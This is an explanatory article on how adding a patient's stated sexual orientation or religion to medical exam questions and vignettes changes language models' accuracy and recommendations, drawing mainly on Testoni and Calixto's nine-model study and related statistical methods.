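# How a patient's stated sexual orientation or religion changes the medical answers of language models

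## What do researchers test when they add a patient's identity to a medical case?

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and people now use them for many medical tasks. A model may answer multiple-choice questions from a licensing exam, which is how developers usually measure its medical knowledge. It may use a patient's notes to recommend how urgently the patient needs care (triage), which tests to order and what treatment to start. It may also draft the doctor's follow-up message to the patient.

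More than half of US physicians use AI in their practice every day, according to a survey by the company Doximity described in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026). Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that one clinical platform, OpenEvidence, had 703,265 monthly users in June 2026, and that about half of all queries concerned clinical decisions.

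The notes given to a language model often record who the patient is as well as what is wrong. A history may mention that a patient is gay or Muslim, and sometimes this matters for care. Often it is irrelevant to the medical problem, and the model's answer should be the same with or without it. A doctor who reads one answer cannot check this, because the doctor doesn't see what the model would have answered about an otherwise identical patient.

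### One case, one changed sentence

Researchers use a paired design to test whether a patient's stated identity changes a model's answer. They take a vignette, a short written patient case that ends in a clinical question, and make copies that differ only in an identity label, the words that state who the patient is. The model answers each copy separately, under the same instructions. Since the symptoms, test results and question are identical, a consistent difference between the answers must come from the label.

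Researchers used written cases to look for bias in doctors and nurses before they tested language models. A doctor who reads the same case twice with one word changed will probably guess the experiment's purpose, so different doctors usually get different versions. A model that receives each version in a fresh conversation has no memory of the other, so researchers can compare the same model's answers to both versions of each case.

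Here is an invented vignette:

> A 41-year-old man comes to the emergency department with severe pain in his left side that began two hours ago and spreads to the groin. He cannot find a comfortable position. His temperature is normal, and a urine test shows blood. What is the most likely diagnosis?

The likely answer is a kidney stone, whoever the man sleeps with. The three versions differ in what stands just before the final question:

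| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled control | (none) |
| Majority label | "The patient identifies as heterosexual." |
| Minority label | "The patient identifies as homosexual." |

The wording and position follow Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, who inserted sentences like these into exam questions.

Comparing the copy that says the patient is gay with the unlabelled control measures the total effect of mentioning it. A hospital might care most about this effect, since it shows how a model's answers change when the fact appears in a note. But the labelled copy also has an extra sentence, containing a detail that exam questions rarely include. Exam writers seldom add irrelevant details, so a model may treat any unusual label as a clue, whichever group it names.

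Comparing the majority label with the control helps show whether the model reacts to the group or to the added sentence. If "heterosexual" changes the answers as much as "homosexual" does, the model is most likely reacting to the added sentence, largely regardless of which group it names. Comparing the majority and minority labels directly is the best test of a reaction to the group, because those copies have the same length and structure and differ in one word. This test is still imperfect because doctors have little reason to write "heterosexual" in a note, so the majority label may itself be unusual.

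A majority label is harder to choose for religion than for sexual orientation, because the majority religion depends on the country. Testoni and Calixto used "Catholic", as a dominant Western religion, alongside "Muslim" and "atheist". There is no reason to think "Catholic" is as neutral for a model as "heterosexual" might be.

*Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) mixes these comparisons. Most of its 38 prompts come in pairs, with and without an LGBTQIA+ identity term. The note about a lesbian patient due for a cervical screening test is paired with one about a heterosexual woman, but the note about a gay man with a runny nose and a cough is paired with one that doesn't mention sexuality. An average over such pairs combines comparisons against a majority label with comparisons against no label.

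The same researchers also discuss where the label goes in the case. Many experiments open with it ("a 30-year-old lesbian patient"), but in a real note a doctor would mention orientation that early only if they thought it relevant. Models also tend to build their answers around whatever comes first in a prompt, so a label in the opening line may have a larger effect than the same words later, in the social history. Chang and colleagues placed their labels where a clinician would most often write them.

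### Errors and changed recommendations

The meaning of a changed answer depends on the kind of question. Exam questions have an answer key. If the correct answer is "kidney stone" and the model chooses it for the control but chooses "appendicitis" for the labelled copy, the second answer is an error. Testoni and Calixto drew their questions from MedQA, a standard collection of medical exam questions. The strongest systems now answer nearly all of these questions correctly, and Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports a score of 100%. If a model answers every unlabelled question correctly, adding a label can only lower its score or leave it unchanged.

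The original answer key is useful only if it is still correct after researchers add the label. For *DiversityMedQA*, Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) changed the gender or ethnicity of patients in MedQA questions and asked GPT-4 to judge whether each change would alter the clinical outcome. This filter removed nearly half of the 1,273 questions, leaving 671 for gender and 665 for ethnicity. The team had no medical professionals and acknowledged that some unsuitable questions may have remained. Testoni and Calixto chose labels meant to be irrelevant to the diagnosis, but they also concede that some may correlate with particular conditions or risks. If a patient's orientation does make another diagnosis more likely, the scoring will count a defensible answer as an error.

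Recommendations have no key at all. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, had a model write 500 emergency-department vignettes and prepared each one in 24 versions, an unlabelled control and 23 with identity labels. Nine other models then answered four questions about every version:

- Is the case urgent?
- Does the patient need no further tests, basic tests, simple imaging or advanced imaging?
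- Should the patient go home, stay for observation, enter a ward or enter intensive care?
- Does the patient need a mental health assessment?

That makes 432,000 answers. Omar and colleagues scored bias as the distance between a group's average answer and the control's average. This is a good measure of how much the label changes the model's answers, but it can't show which answer was better, because the control answer may itself be wrong. Suppose a model recommends a mental health assessment for 20% of unlabelled patients and 30% of gay patients. The model may be recommending assessments that gay patients don't need, or failing to recommend assessments that unlabelled patients do need. A clinician's judgement or a treatment guideline is needed to tell which.

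Free-text answers need even more human reading. In one task, Chang and colleagues asked models to draft a message about quitting smoking, once for a nonbinary patient with anxiety and once for a man with anxiety. Reviewers with medical training read the responses and judged whether they were safe, accurate, unbiased and respectful of privacy. This reviewing takes a lot of work, which largely explains why the study has 38 prompts while the emergency-department study has hundreds of thousands of answers.

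### Telling an effect from chance

Suppose a model answers 2,364 exam questions, the number in Testoni and Calixto's study, once without a label and once with a minority label. In this invented example, 150 answers go from right to wrong and 100 go from wrong to right. The other 2,114 are right both times or wrong both times. The model gets 50 fewer questions right with the label, so its accuracy falls by 2.1 percentage points.

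Some of those changes would have happened anyway. Models usually pick their words with a degree of randomness, and the same unaltered question can get different answers on different runs. Random changes of this kind should go in each direction about equally often. McNemar's test, which Testoni and Calixto applied to accuracy, measures how far the changes depart from an even split. With *b* for the number of questions that go from right to wrong and *c* for the number that go from wrong to right, the statistic is:

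(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (150 − 100)² / (150 + 100) = 2,500 / 250 = 10

If the label had no effect on accuracy, this number would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would reach 10 or more less than 0.2% of the time.

The calculation excludes questions the model got right both times or wrong both times. The statistic depends on the imbalance relative to the total number of switches. If 550 questions had gone from right to wrong and 500 from wrong to right, the net loss would again be 50 questions. But the statistic would be only 2.4, because a model that switches so often could lose 50 questions by chance.

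Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. If the model in the first example answered 1,900 questions correctly without the label and 1,850 with it, a test that treats the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions would give a statistic of about 3.2 on the same data, which is below the threshold. Omar and colleagues used independent t-tests, which ignore the link between each labelled vignette and its own control, and Rawat and colleagues used Z-tests on overall accuracies. A non-significant result from tests like these is fairly weak evidence that the label has no effect.

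Researchers can also mistake chance differences for real effects. A design with 23 labels, nine models and four questions allows 828 comparisons with the control. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about 41 of them look significant. Not all researchers adjust their results for this, so a striking result for one group in one model is weaker evidence than a pattern that recurs across models.

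Net accuracy can also hide many changed answers. In the worked example, it fell by 2.1 points, while 250 questions, more than a tenth of the total, switched between right and wrong. The model lost the correct answer on 150 of them and gained it on 100, but the gains don't help the patients whose answers became wrong.

### What the labels name

Sexual orientation covers identity (what people call themselves), behaviour (whom they have sex with) and attraction. These often don't match. *Sexual communication patterns of heterosexual-identified men who have sex with men* reports an estimate that 0.5 to 3.5% of heterosexual men have sex with men. *Population Percentage and Population Size of Men Who Have Sex With Men* found that, in pooled US surveys, 3.4% of men were gay or bisexual by identity and 4.9% by attraction.

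The difference between identity and behaviour matters in medicine because infections spread through behaviour. "The patient identifies as homosexual" doesn't tell us whether the man has had one partner, many or none. A model that infers a high risk of HIV from this sentence is making an assumption about his behaviour.

Gender identity is separate from sexual orientation. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) describes gender identity as a core element of a person's sense of self, and a transgender person can have any sexual orientation. Some transgender patients take hormones, which may matter for a dose or a test result, whereas being gay involves no comparable treatment. Researchers nevertheless often report on "LGBTQIA+ patients" as one group, which Chang and colleagues criticise because the subgroups have different health needs. A large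 effect for transgender patients could make the group's average look alarming even if the model's answers for gay men didn't change.

Some labels combine two identities. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested labels such as "Black transgender woman" in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*. Researchers have to test the identities separately as well as together to learn how each one affects a model's answers. Levartovsky and colleagues say that testing every combination might reveal patterns their study missed.

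The same study lists "Arab" and "Middle Eastern" among its categories of race and ethnicity. A result for Arab patients shouldn't be read as evidence about Muslims, because many Arabs are Christian and most Muslims are not Arab. To test the effect of religion, researchers have to state the patient's religion in the case.

### From race and gender to orientation and religion

Early work on medical bias in language models mostly concerned race and gender. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) took 19 teaching cases and changed only the patient's gender and race or ethnicity. They picked cases in which the list of possible diagnoses should be the same for everyone, so they left out lower abdominal pain, where doctors consider different causes in women and men. They also used cases that other researchers had written to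 test cardiologists and nurses for bias. GPT-4 was more likely to list diagnoses that stereotype certain races, ethnicities and genders. The study compared the groups with one another, which can reveal unequal treatment but doesn't show how GPT-4 answers when a note leaves out race and gender.

Researchers began testing sexual orientation and religion later. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research published up to July 2024 and found 24 studies that met its criteria. Sixteen examined gender and eleven race or ethnicity. One looked at sexual orientation, as part of a test of several kinds of bias in GPT-3.5, and one included religion, using two older and much smaller models.

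## Do models answer medical questions less accurately when the patient is described as gay?

Models usually answer medical questions slightly less accurately when the patient is described as gay. Testoni and Calixto gave nine language models 2,364 medical exam questions, then gave them the same questions with one sentence added: "The patient identifies as homosexual." All nine models got fewer questions right with the added sentence. The drops in accuracy ranged from a third of a percentage point to 7.2 points, with a median of 2.6, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. Most of the evidence on exam accuracy comes from this one experiment.

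### How the experiment worked

The questions come from MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues built from real and mock medical licensing exams that anyone can read online (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020). Its English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the US exam, each with four options, one of them correct, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Testoni and Calixto kept only questions about patients aged 18 or over. They removed questions that already mentioned sexual orientation or religion, and set aside questions on psychiatry and substance use for a separate analysis. They then randomly selected 2,364 of the remaining questions.

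That is more than the 1,273 questions that Jin and colleagues reserved for testing, so the sample must include some that they released for training. Models may have seen these questions and their answers in training, which would raise their scores on the unlabelled versions. Adding a sentence that names any group could then lower accuracy just by making the question less familiar.

The label looks out of place in a full-length question. One published example, which uses a religious label, describes a 75-year-old woman who is breathless when she lies flat and sleeps on three pillows. It lists her medicines, family history, blood pressure, heart sounds, chest X-ray and heart ultrasound. It then states her religion, where no doctor would put it in a note, and asks which change in her heart muscle is most likely.

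The nine models range from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The "3B" means three billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and models with more parameters usually store more knowledge. Anyone can download seven of the nine. Two of these, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and OpenBioLLM-70B, are versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other developers adapted for medicine.

Testoni and Calixto gave each model the vignette, the question and the four options, and told it to reply with only a single letter. Each model answered every version ten times, with some randomness in its output and the options in a new order each time. They used all ten answers to estimate the model's confidence. To measure accuracy, they scored one answer picked at random, because a doctor using such a system would normally see only one.

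Scoring a single answer adds some noise, since a model that gives two options similar probabilities may pick either, but McNemar's test accounts for this.

Models sometimes did not follow the instruction to answer with one letter. Llama-3.1-8B failed most often, and on 9% of questions fewer than half of its ten replies contained a readable choice. Testoni and Calixto found no significant difference in how often such failures occurred between the labelled and unlabelled versions, so the failures are unlikely to explain the lost accuracy.

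### Results for the nine models

The changes in this table are percentage-point differences from the unlabelled control. The fifth column gives the change for "homosexual" as a number of questions out of 2,364.

| Model | Accuracy with no label | Change with "heterosexual" | Change with "homosexual" | Questions lost with "homosexual" | Is that loss significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.58% | +0.72 | −0.33 | 8 | No |
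| Qwen3-4B | 56.77% | −1.52 | −3.39 | 80 | Yes |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 64.21% | −1.60 | −2.37 | 56 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.57% | −1.65 | −2.62 | 62 | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.39% | −0.25 | −0.97 | 23 | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.31% | −1.74 | −2.92 | 69 | Yes |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.44% | −2.65 | −7.21 | 170 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.43% | −1.40 | −3.05 | 72 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.21% | −0.80 | −1.35 | 32 | Yes |

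OpenBioLLM-70B answered about 170 fewer of the 2,364 questions correctly when the patient was described as gay, a loss of one in 14. Chance can't plausibly explain a loss this large. McNemar's test squares the net loss and divides it by the number of questions on which the model switched between right and wrong. Even if it had switched on all 2,364, the statistic would be 170² / 2,364, or about 12, well above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84.

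Describing the patient as gay raised the number of questions GPT-5.1 got wrong from about 255 to about 287. The increase of about 32 is only one in 74 questions, but it is an eighth more errors, because GPT-5.1 made few errors without the label.

Qwen3-30B answered 23 fewer questions correctly with the label. This drop was not statistically significant, which means that well over 100 of its answers must have switched between right and wrong. Testoni and Calixto report only the net change for each model, so their results can't show how many of those switches the label caused.

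The researchers compared eight labels with the control in each of nine models, and they don't describe any correction for making 72 comparisons. This hardly matters for the "homosexual" label, because seven of the nine models showed a statistically significant result. If the label had no effect, fewer than one would be expected to on average.

The evidence that "homosexual" lowers accuracy more than "heterosexual" is weaker when each model is considered separately. "Homosexual" lowered accuracy more in all nine models, but "heterosexual" also lowered it in eight of them. Testoni and Calixto mark the difference as significant for OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-4.1-mini.

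More capable models did not reliably lose less accuracy when a label was added. Llama-3.1-70B answered 84% of unlabelled questions correctly, compared with 58% for Llama-3.1-8B, but its accuracy fell slightly more with the label, and the smallest model's accuracy fell the least.

Adapting a model for medicine didn't prevent the loss of accuracy either. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost about as much as the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B, and OpenBioLLM-70B lost more than twice as much as Llama-3.1-70B. But the OpenBioLLM family may be unusually unstable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added the patient's race and sex to 150 MedQA questions and compared six models. The smaller OpenBioLLM-8B changed its answers most often, in 59.3% of comparisons. MedGemma 27B, also a medical model, changed its answers least often, in 16.0%.

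The ranking in that study is more trustworthy than the exact rates. The six models' rates average 36%, but the paper gives an overall rate of 20.3% for the same comparisons. The added text also gave many patients' age as 45 regardless of the case, so one vignette about a 25-year-old woman began by introducing a 45-year-old man. Some answers must have changed because of such contradictions. Still, the result suggests that the 7.2-point loss reflects something about OpenBioLLM and is a poor guide to the general effect of medical training.

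An earlier study, *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2024), found a similar loss in an older model, GPT-4. On questions from MedQA and a second exam collection, MedMCQA, GPT-4's error rate rose 2.8 points, from 17.3% without a label to 20.1% when the patient was "LGBT+". This is weak support for an effect of sexual orientation, partly because "LGBT+" also covers gender identity. The study's other results also raise doubts about its method. GPT-4's error rate was 12.6% for low-income patients and 32.2% for disabled patients, but between 17.7% and 18.4% for every race label. Differences that large suggest that something besides the label may have varied between the groups.

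None of these figures measures harm to patients. Testoni and Calixto caution that the consequences of even a 7.2-point drop depend on how a clinic uses the model and when a clinician steps in. Real cases also often lack the tidy facts and single right answer of an exam question.

### A different word and a different position

"Homosexual" is a dated word that many gay people dislike, and it may appear in different kinds of text from "gay". If models associate it with old psychiatric writing or hostile commentary, the results might reveal little about how they treat a patient whose notes use ordinary language. Testoni and Calixto chose the word to make the test harsh and because it still appears in older records and on questionnaires. They then repeated the experiment with "gay" on six of the models.

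In tests of four models, they also moved the label from a separate sentence before the question into the question's opening phrase, as in "A 45-year-old patient who identifies as homosexual". The table compares the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | "Homosexual", separate sentence | "Gay", separate sentence | "Homosexual", opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −3.39 | −2.46 | −1.99 |
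| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | −2.37 | −4.78 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.62 | −1.44 | not reported |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.97 | −1.66 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −2.92 | −3.10 | −1.36 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −7.21 | −6.38 | −3.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −3.05 | not reported | −1.48 |

Accuracy fell by almost the same amount with either word, averaging 3.2 points across the six models with "homosexual" and 3.3 with "gay". So the main result doesn't depend on one old-fashioned term, at least for models that anyone can download. Testoni and Calixto didn't report this check for either of the OpenAI models, and it compared "gay" only with no label, not with "straight".

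The individual models were less consistent. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost twice as much accuracy with "gay" as with "homosexual", while Llama-3.1-8B lost about half as much with "gay" as with "homosexual". The two words name the same group, so differences of one or two points between models aren't reliable enough to rank them, for example Llama-3.1-8B against Qwen3-4B.

Moving the label to the opening phrase mattered more. The drop in accuracy from "homosexual" shrank by about half in OpenBioLLM-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, and by about 40% in Qwen3-4B, but all four models still did worse than with no label. The drop from "heterosexual" also shrank in all four.

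Chang and colleagues' argument about opening lines would predict the opposite. A plausible explanation is that a separate sentence just before the question looks important, because exam writers often put a decisive test result there. The same words in the opening phrase look like routine description because they sit beside the patient's age.

Testoni and Calixto didn't test a label in the social history, where a doctor would be most likely to write it. They say the effect could be larger or smaller in real notes than in their experiment, because doctors mention social details in many ways. The result for the opening phrase suggests that their main figures may be too high for real notes, at least for multiple-choice questions.

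### Questions without answer options

Doctors don't usually give a model four options to choose from, so Testoni and Calixto tested whether the effect depends on the exam format by removing the options and having three models answer in their own words. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, rewrote the questions, for example changing "Which of the following is the most likely pathology" to "What is the most likely pathology". The researchers checked 100 of the rewritten questions by hand.

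| Model | Accuracy with no label | Change with "heterosexual" | Change with "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.12% | −1.51 | −3.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.47% | +0.17 | −1.82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.25% | −0.64 | −3.81 |

On the open-ended questions, all three models did significantly worse with the "homosexual" label, including Qwen3-30B, whose loss on the multiple-choice questions was not significant. The loss was larger than on the multiple-choice questions for every model, and it grew most for GPT-5.1, from 1.35 points to 3.81. The difference between the two labels also grew, from less than one point for each model to between 2 and 3.2 points. Testoni and Calixto mark the difference on the open-ended questions as significant for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.1.

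One possible reason is that answer options limit how much a label can reduce accuracy. The label might make a model more likely to suggest an HIV-related disease. If none of the four options is related to HIV, the model can't give that answer and may well choose the right one. Without options, it can name any disease. If this is correct, multiple-choice tests understate the loss of accuracy on the open-ended questions that doctors ask. But three models are too few to be sure.

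Open-ended answers are also harder to mark. GPT-5-mini grouped each model's answers to a question by clinical meaning, then marked one answer from each group against the exam's answer key and applied the result to the whole group. It was instructed to accept synonyms and differences in detail. For example, if the answer in the key was "ceftriaxone", it should accept "third-generation cephalosporin", the class of antibiotics that includes ceftriaxone.

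Accuracy on questions that gave the patient no label was much lower in this format, with GPT-5.1 falling from 89% to 69%. Part of the reason is surely that the questions are harder without answer options. Testoni and Calixto also acknowledge that comparing free text with a single answer key can deny credit to reasonable answers that the exam's writers didn't anticipate.

To check the judge, an intensive care doctor marked 82 of the answers under the same written instructions. The doctor and GPT-5-mini agreed on 89% of them, which means they disagreed on about nine. Since two markers will sometimes agree by luck, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected from chance:

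κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With 89% observed agreement, this implies a chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.89 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.78.

A judge that disagrees with a doctor on 11% of answers could still detect a change of four points if its errors are unrelated to the label. Such errors make the measured effect smaller. If the judge misjudged 11% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, whatever the label, a true fall of 4.9 points would show up as a fall of about 3.8.

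The main concern is that the judge may mark answers about gay patients more harshly. Testoni and Calixto raise this possibility because the judge is itself a language model and may have its own biases. Nine disagreements are far too few to rule it out. Doctors could settle the question by marking several hundred answers from each version without knowing which label the model had seen.

The multiple-choice results don't have this weakness, because scoring them requires only the answer key. The other format complements them because it is closer to how doctors use these systems.

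### Two published failures

Testoni and Calixto describe two cases in which a right answer became wrong when they added the "homosexual" label.

In the first, a multiple-choice question, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B correctly chose osteoarthritis, a gradual breakdown of the joints, when the patient's sexual orientation was not stated. When the patient was described as gay, it chose gout, a painful inflammation caused by uric acid crystals.

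In the second, an open-ended question, the patient had kidney failure and cirrhosis, which is permanent scarring of the liver. Without the label, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed the kidney failure to hepatorenal syndrome, in which severe liver disease causes the kidneys to fail. Adding the label changed its answer to HIV-associated nephropathy, a kidney disease that affects some people with HIV. Nothing in the vignette supported this answer. A doctor who trusted it might look for an infection the patient doesn't have while the liver disease gets worse.

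In the second case, the model seems to have inferred HIV from a stereotype about gay patients. Testoni and Calixto interpret it this way too, and suggest that identity labels can trigger associations that override the clinical evidence. GPT-5.1's confidence also remained high. The researchers measured confidence by how well the ten answers agreed, so the error was probably not limited to one of them.

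The gout case is harder to explain as a stereotype because gout is not commonly associated with being gay. The model answered with only a letter, so there is no reasoning to examine. It may have given the two diagnoses similar probabilities and switched between them for reasons unrelated to the patient's orientation.

Such errors happen, but we can't tell how often from two examples chosen by researchers. If GPT-5.1 shifted towards HIV in most of the cases it newly got wrong, stereotyping would be the main problem. If it did so in one case out of fifty, the main problem would be something else, such as a general sensitivity to odd sentences, and the HIV case would be only the most striking example. Testoni and Calixto call for further work on how common these failures are.

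Researchers could fairly easily take every question that a model got right without the label "homosexual" and wrong with it, and count how many of the new answers involve HIV or another sexually transmitted infection. They could then do the same for "heterosexual". A higher count for "homosexual" would be good evidence of stereotyping.

They could also compare the results for male and female patients. The experiment used "homosexual" for both, but the association with HIV mainly concerns gay men. If the label lowers accuracy as much on questions about women as on questions about men, an HIV stereotype can't be the whole explanation. Testoni and Calixto report neither comparison.

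### Models that reason before answering

All nine models in the main experiment answered without first working through the problem. Many newer systems are reasoning models, which generate a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Testoni and Calixto ran GPT-5.1 in its standard mode, which skips these steps. The other models could not reason in writing because they were instructed to reply with a single letter. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, but the study used it only to rewrite questions and to group and grade answers.

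Reasoning could help or hurt accuracy. A model that goes through the symptoms and test results one by one may conclude that the patient's orientation has no bearing on them. But it also has more opportunity to base an argument on a stereotype, and Testoni and Calixto cite research suggesting that written reasoning can bring out or even amplify social stereotypes. They left the question for future work.

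The strongest systems also score higher than any model in this experiment. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam correctly. The exams differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.1's 89%. Llama-3.1-70B's loss of 69 questions shows that high accuracy on unlabelled questions doesn't guarantee stable answers. But if nearly every question is easy for a model, it may have fewer borderline answers that an irrelevant sentence could change.

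## What happens when the patient's religion is stated?

Models answer medical exam questions slightly less accurately when the question states the patient's religion. The average drop is about as small as when the question says the patient is heterosexual. This evidence comes from a single experiment, in which Testoni and Calixto added "The patient is Catholic", "The patient is Muslim" or "The patient is atheist" to the same 2,364 questions they used to test sexual orientation. Researchers have published very little on religion in other medical settings.

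### Accuracy with each religious label

The table shows the change in accuracy from the unlabelled control, in percentage points. The last column repeats the results for "heterosexual" for comparison.

| Model | "Catholic" | "Muslim" | "Atheist" | "Heterosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.15 | +0.09 | +0.60 | +0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.51 | −1.06 | −0.51 | −1.52 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | −1.10 | −2.41 | −0.72 | −1.60 |
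| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.52 | −1.31 | −0.12 | −1.65 |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.97 | −1.60 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.77 | −1.48 | −1.10 | −1.74 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −1.86 | −2.06 | −2.19 | −2.65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −1.53 | −1.15 | −0.55 | −1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.84 | −0.63 | −0.67 | −0.80 |
| Average | −0.77 | −1.29 | −0.61 | −1.21 |

The largest loss was for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which answered 57 fewer of the 2,364 questions correctly when the patient was described as "Muslim". The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 27 more correctly with "Catholic". Testoni and Calixto found that "Catholic" and "Muslim" caused only occasional significant drops. Three religious labels and nine models give 27 comparisons, so chance alone would make one or two look significant.

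Accuracy fell in 23 of the 27 comparisons, which suggests a small real loss. But the three comparisons for each model share one control score, so a model that happened to do unusually well on the unlabelled questions would appear to lose accuracy with all three labels.

On average, "Muslim" lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point, or 12 questions, more than "Catholic" did. Accuracy was lower with "Muslim" than with "Catholic" in six of the nine models, and lower than with "atheist" in seven. This is weak evidence that the models respond to Islam in particular, because the study reports no significance tests between religions and accuracy was lower with "Muslim" than with "heterosexual" in only three models.

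The hint is weaker when the label is placed elsewhere in the question. Testoni and Calixto tested the religious labels again on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, this time with the religion in the question's opening phrase. "Catholic" and "Muslim" each lowered scores by 1.1 points on average, and "atheist" lowered them by 0.7.

All of these results come from multiple-choice questions. The loss from "homosexual" was larger on questions without answer options, but the researchers didn't test religious labels on those. The small effects in the table may therefore not hold for the open-ended questions that doctors ask.

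### Do two labels do more harm than one?

Testoni and Calixto also tested combined labels, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual and is Catholic." They conclude that mentioning both identities often does more harm than the sum of the harms from mentioning each alone, but their accuracy figures mostly don't support this.

Two effects are additive if together they change the result by the sum of their separate changes. If "homosexual" costs a model 2 points and "Catholic" costs it 1, additive effects would cost 3 points. The departure from additivity, which statisticians call the interaction, is:

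interaction = change with both labels − (change with label A + change with label B)

A negative interaction means that the combined label does more harm than the separate labels do in total, and a positive interaction means that it does less.

| Model | "Homosexual" alone | With "Catholic" | With "Muslim" | With "atheist" | Which combinations are worse than the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.33 | −3.46 | −1.31 | −2.66 | All three |
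| Qwen3-4B | −3.39 | −1.10 | −1.86 | −2.46 | None |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | −2.37 | −5.58 | −4.44 | −4.27 | Catholic, atheist |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.62 | −4.19 | −2.32 | −3.38 | Catholic, atheist |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.97 | −1.39 | −2.28 | −1.73 | Atheist |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −2.92 | −3.47 | −1.95 | −2.84 | None |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −7.21 | −5.10 | −2.65 | −3.78 | None |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −3.05 | −2.46 | −3.56 | −2.88 | None |
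| GPT-5.1 | −1.35 | −0.59 | −1.44 | −1.52 | None |
| Average | −2.69 | −3.04 | −2.42 | −2.84 | None |

Testoni and Calixto give Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B as an example. It lost 2.37 points with the label "homosexual" and 1.10 with "Catholic". With both labels it lost 5.58 points, rather than the 3.47 expected if the effects were additive. The difference is an interaction of −2.11 points, or about 50 extra wrong answers. They report that the combined loss is significantly larger than the loss from either label alone.

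OpenBioLLM-70B shows the opposite. Used separately, the labels "homosexual" and "Muslim" lowered its score by a total of 9.27 points, but the combined label lowered it by only 2.65. Adding "Muslim" to "homosexual" therefore corrected 108 answers that the model got wrong with "homosexual" alone, which is hard to explain with a stereotype.

Across all nine models, the combined label led to worse results than either of its parts alone in 15 of 27 cases. This isn't good evidence that the effects of the two parts compound. Even if adding religion to "homosexual" had no effect at all, random variation would make the combined label's results worse than those for "homosexual" alone about half the time, which is close to 15 of 27.

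The combined label did worse than the sum in only 8 of the 27 cases. Three of those are from Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, and in another the difference is about one question. If the effects were exactly additive, random variation should put about half the cases on each side of the sum.

The averages show the same pattern. "Homosexual" alone lowered scores by an average of 2.7 points. With a religion added, the average loss was between 2.4 and 3.0 points, always less than the sum of the losses from each label alone. OpenBioLLM-70B strongly influences this result. Without it, the average loss was 2.1 points for "homosexual" alone and 2.6 for the combined labels, close to the 2.9 expected if the effects were additive.

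The sum is a flawed benchmark because a combined label adds only one sentence to the question, just as each single label does. If part of the loss comes from having any extra sentence, the sum counts that part twice. The loss from a combined label could then be smaller than the sum even if the two identities did compound each other.

The copies that add "heterosexual" plus a religion are a useful comparison because they also add one sentence with two identities. Testoni and Calixto tested them on five models. Accuracy fell in all 15 cases, by 1.9 points on average, compared with 3.3 for "homosexual" plus a religion in the same models. The combined "heterosexual" label lowered accuracy more than either part alone in 8 of the 15 cases, and more than the sum of the two separate drops in 3. For "homosexual" plus a religion, the counts were 9 and 5, so most of the apparent compounding also occurs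 with a majority label.

A better test compares the gap between "homosexual" and "heterosexual" with and without a stated religion. Without a religion, the five models lost an average of 1.6 points more with "homosexual" than with "heterosexual". With one, they lost 1.4 points more, so the gap didn't widen on average. But it grew with every religion in Llama-3.1-8B, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-30B, and shrank with every religion in Llama-3.1-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B. Some models may therefore really respond more strongly to "homosexual" when a religion is also stated.

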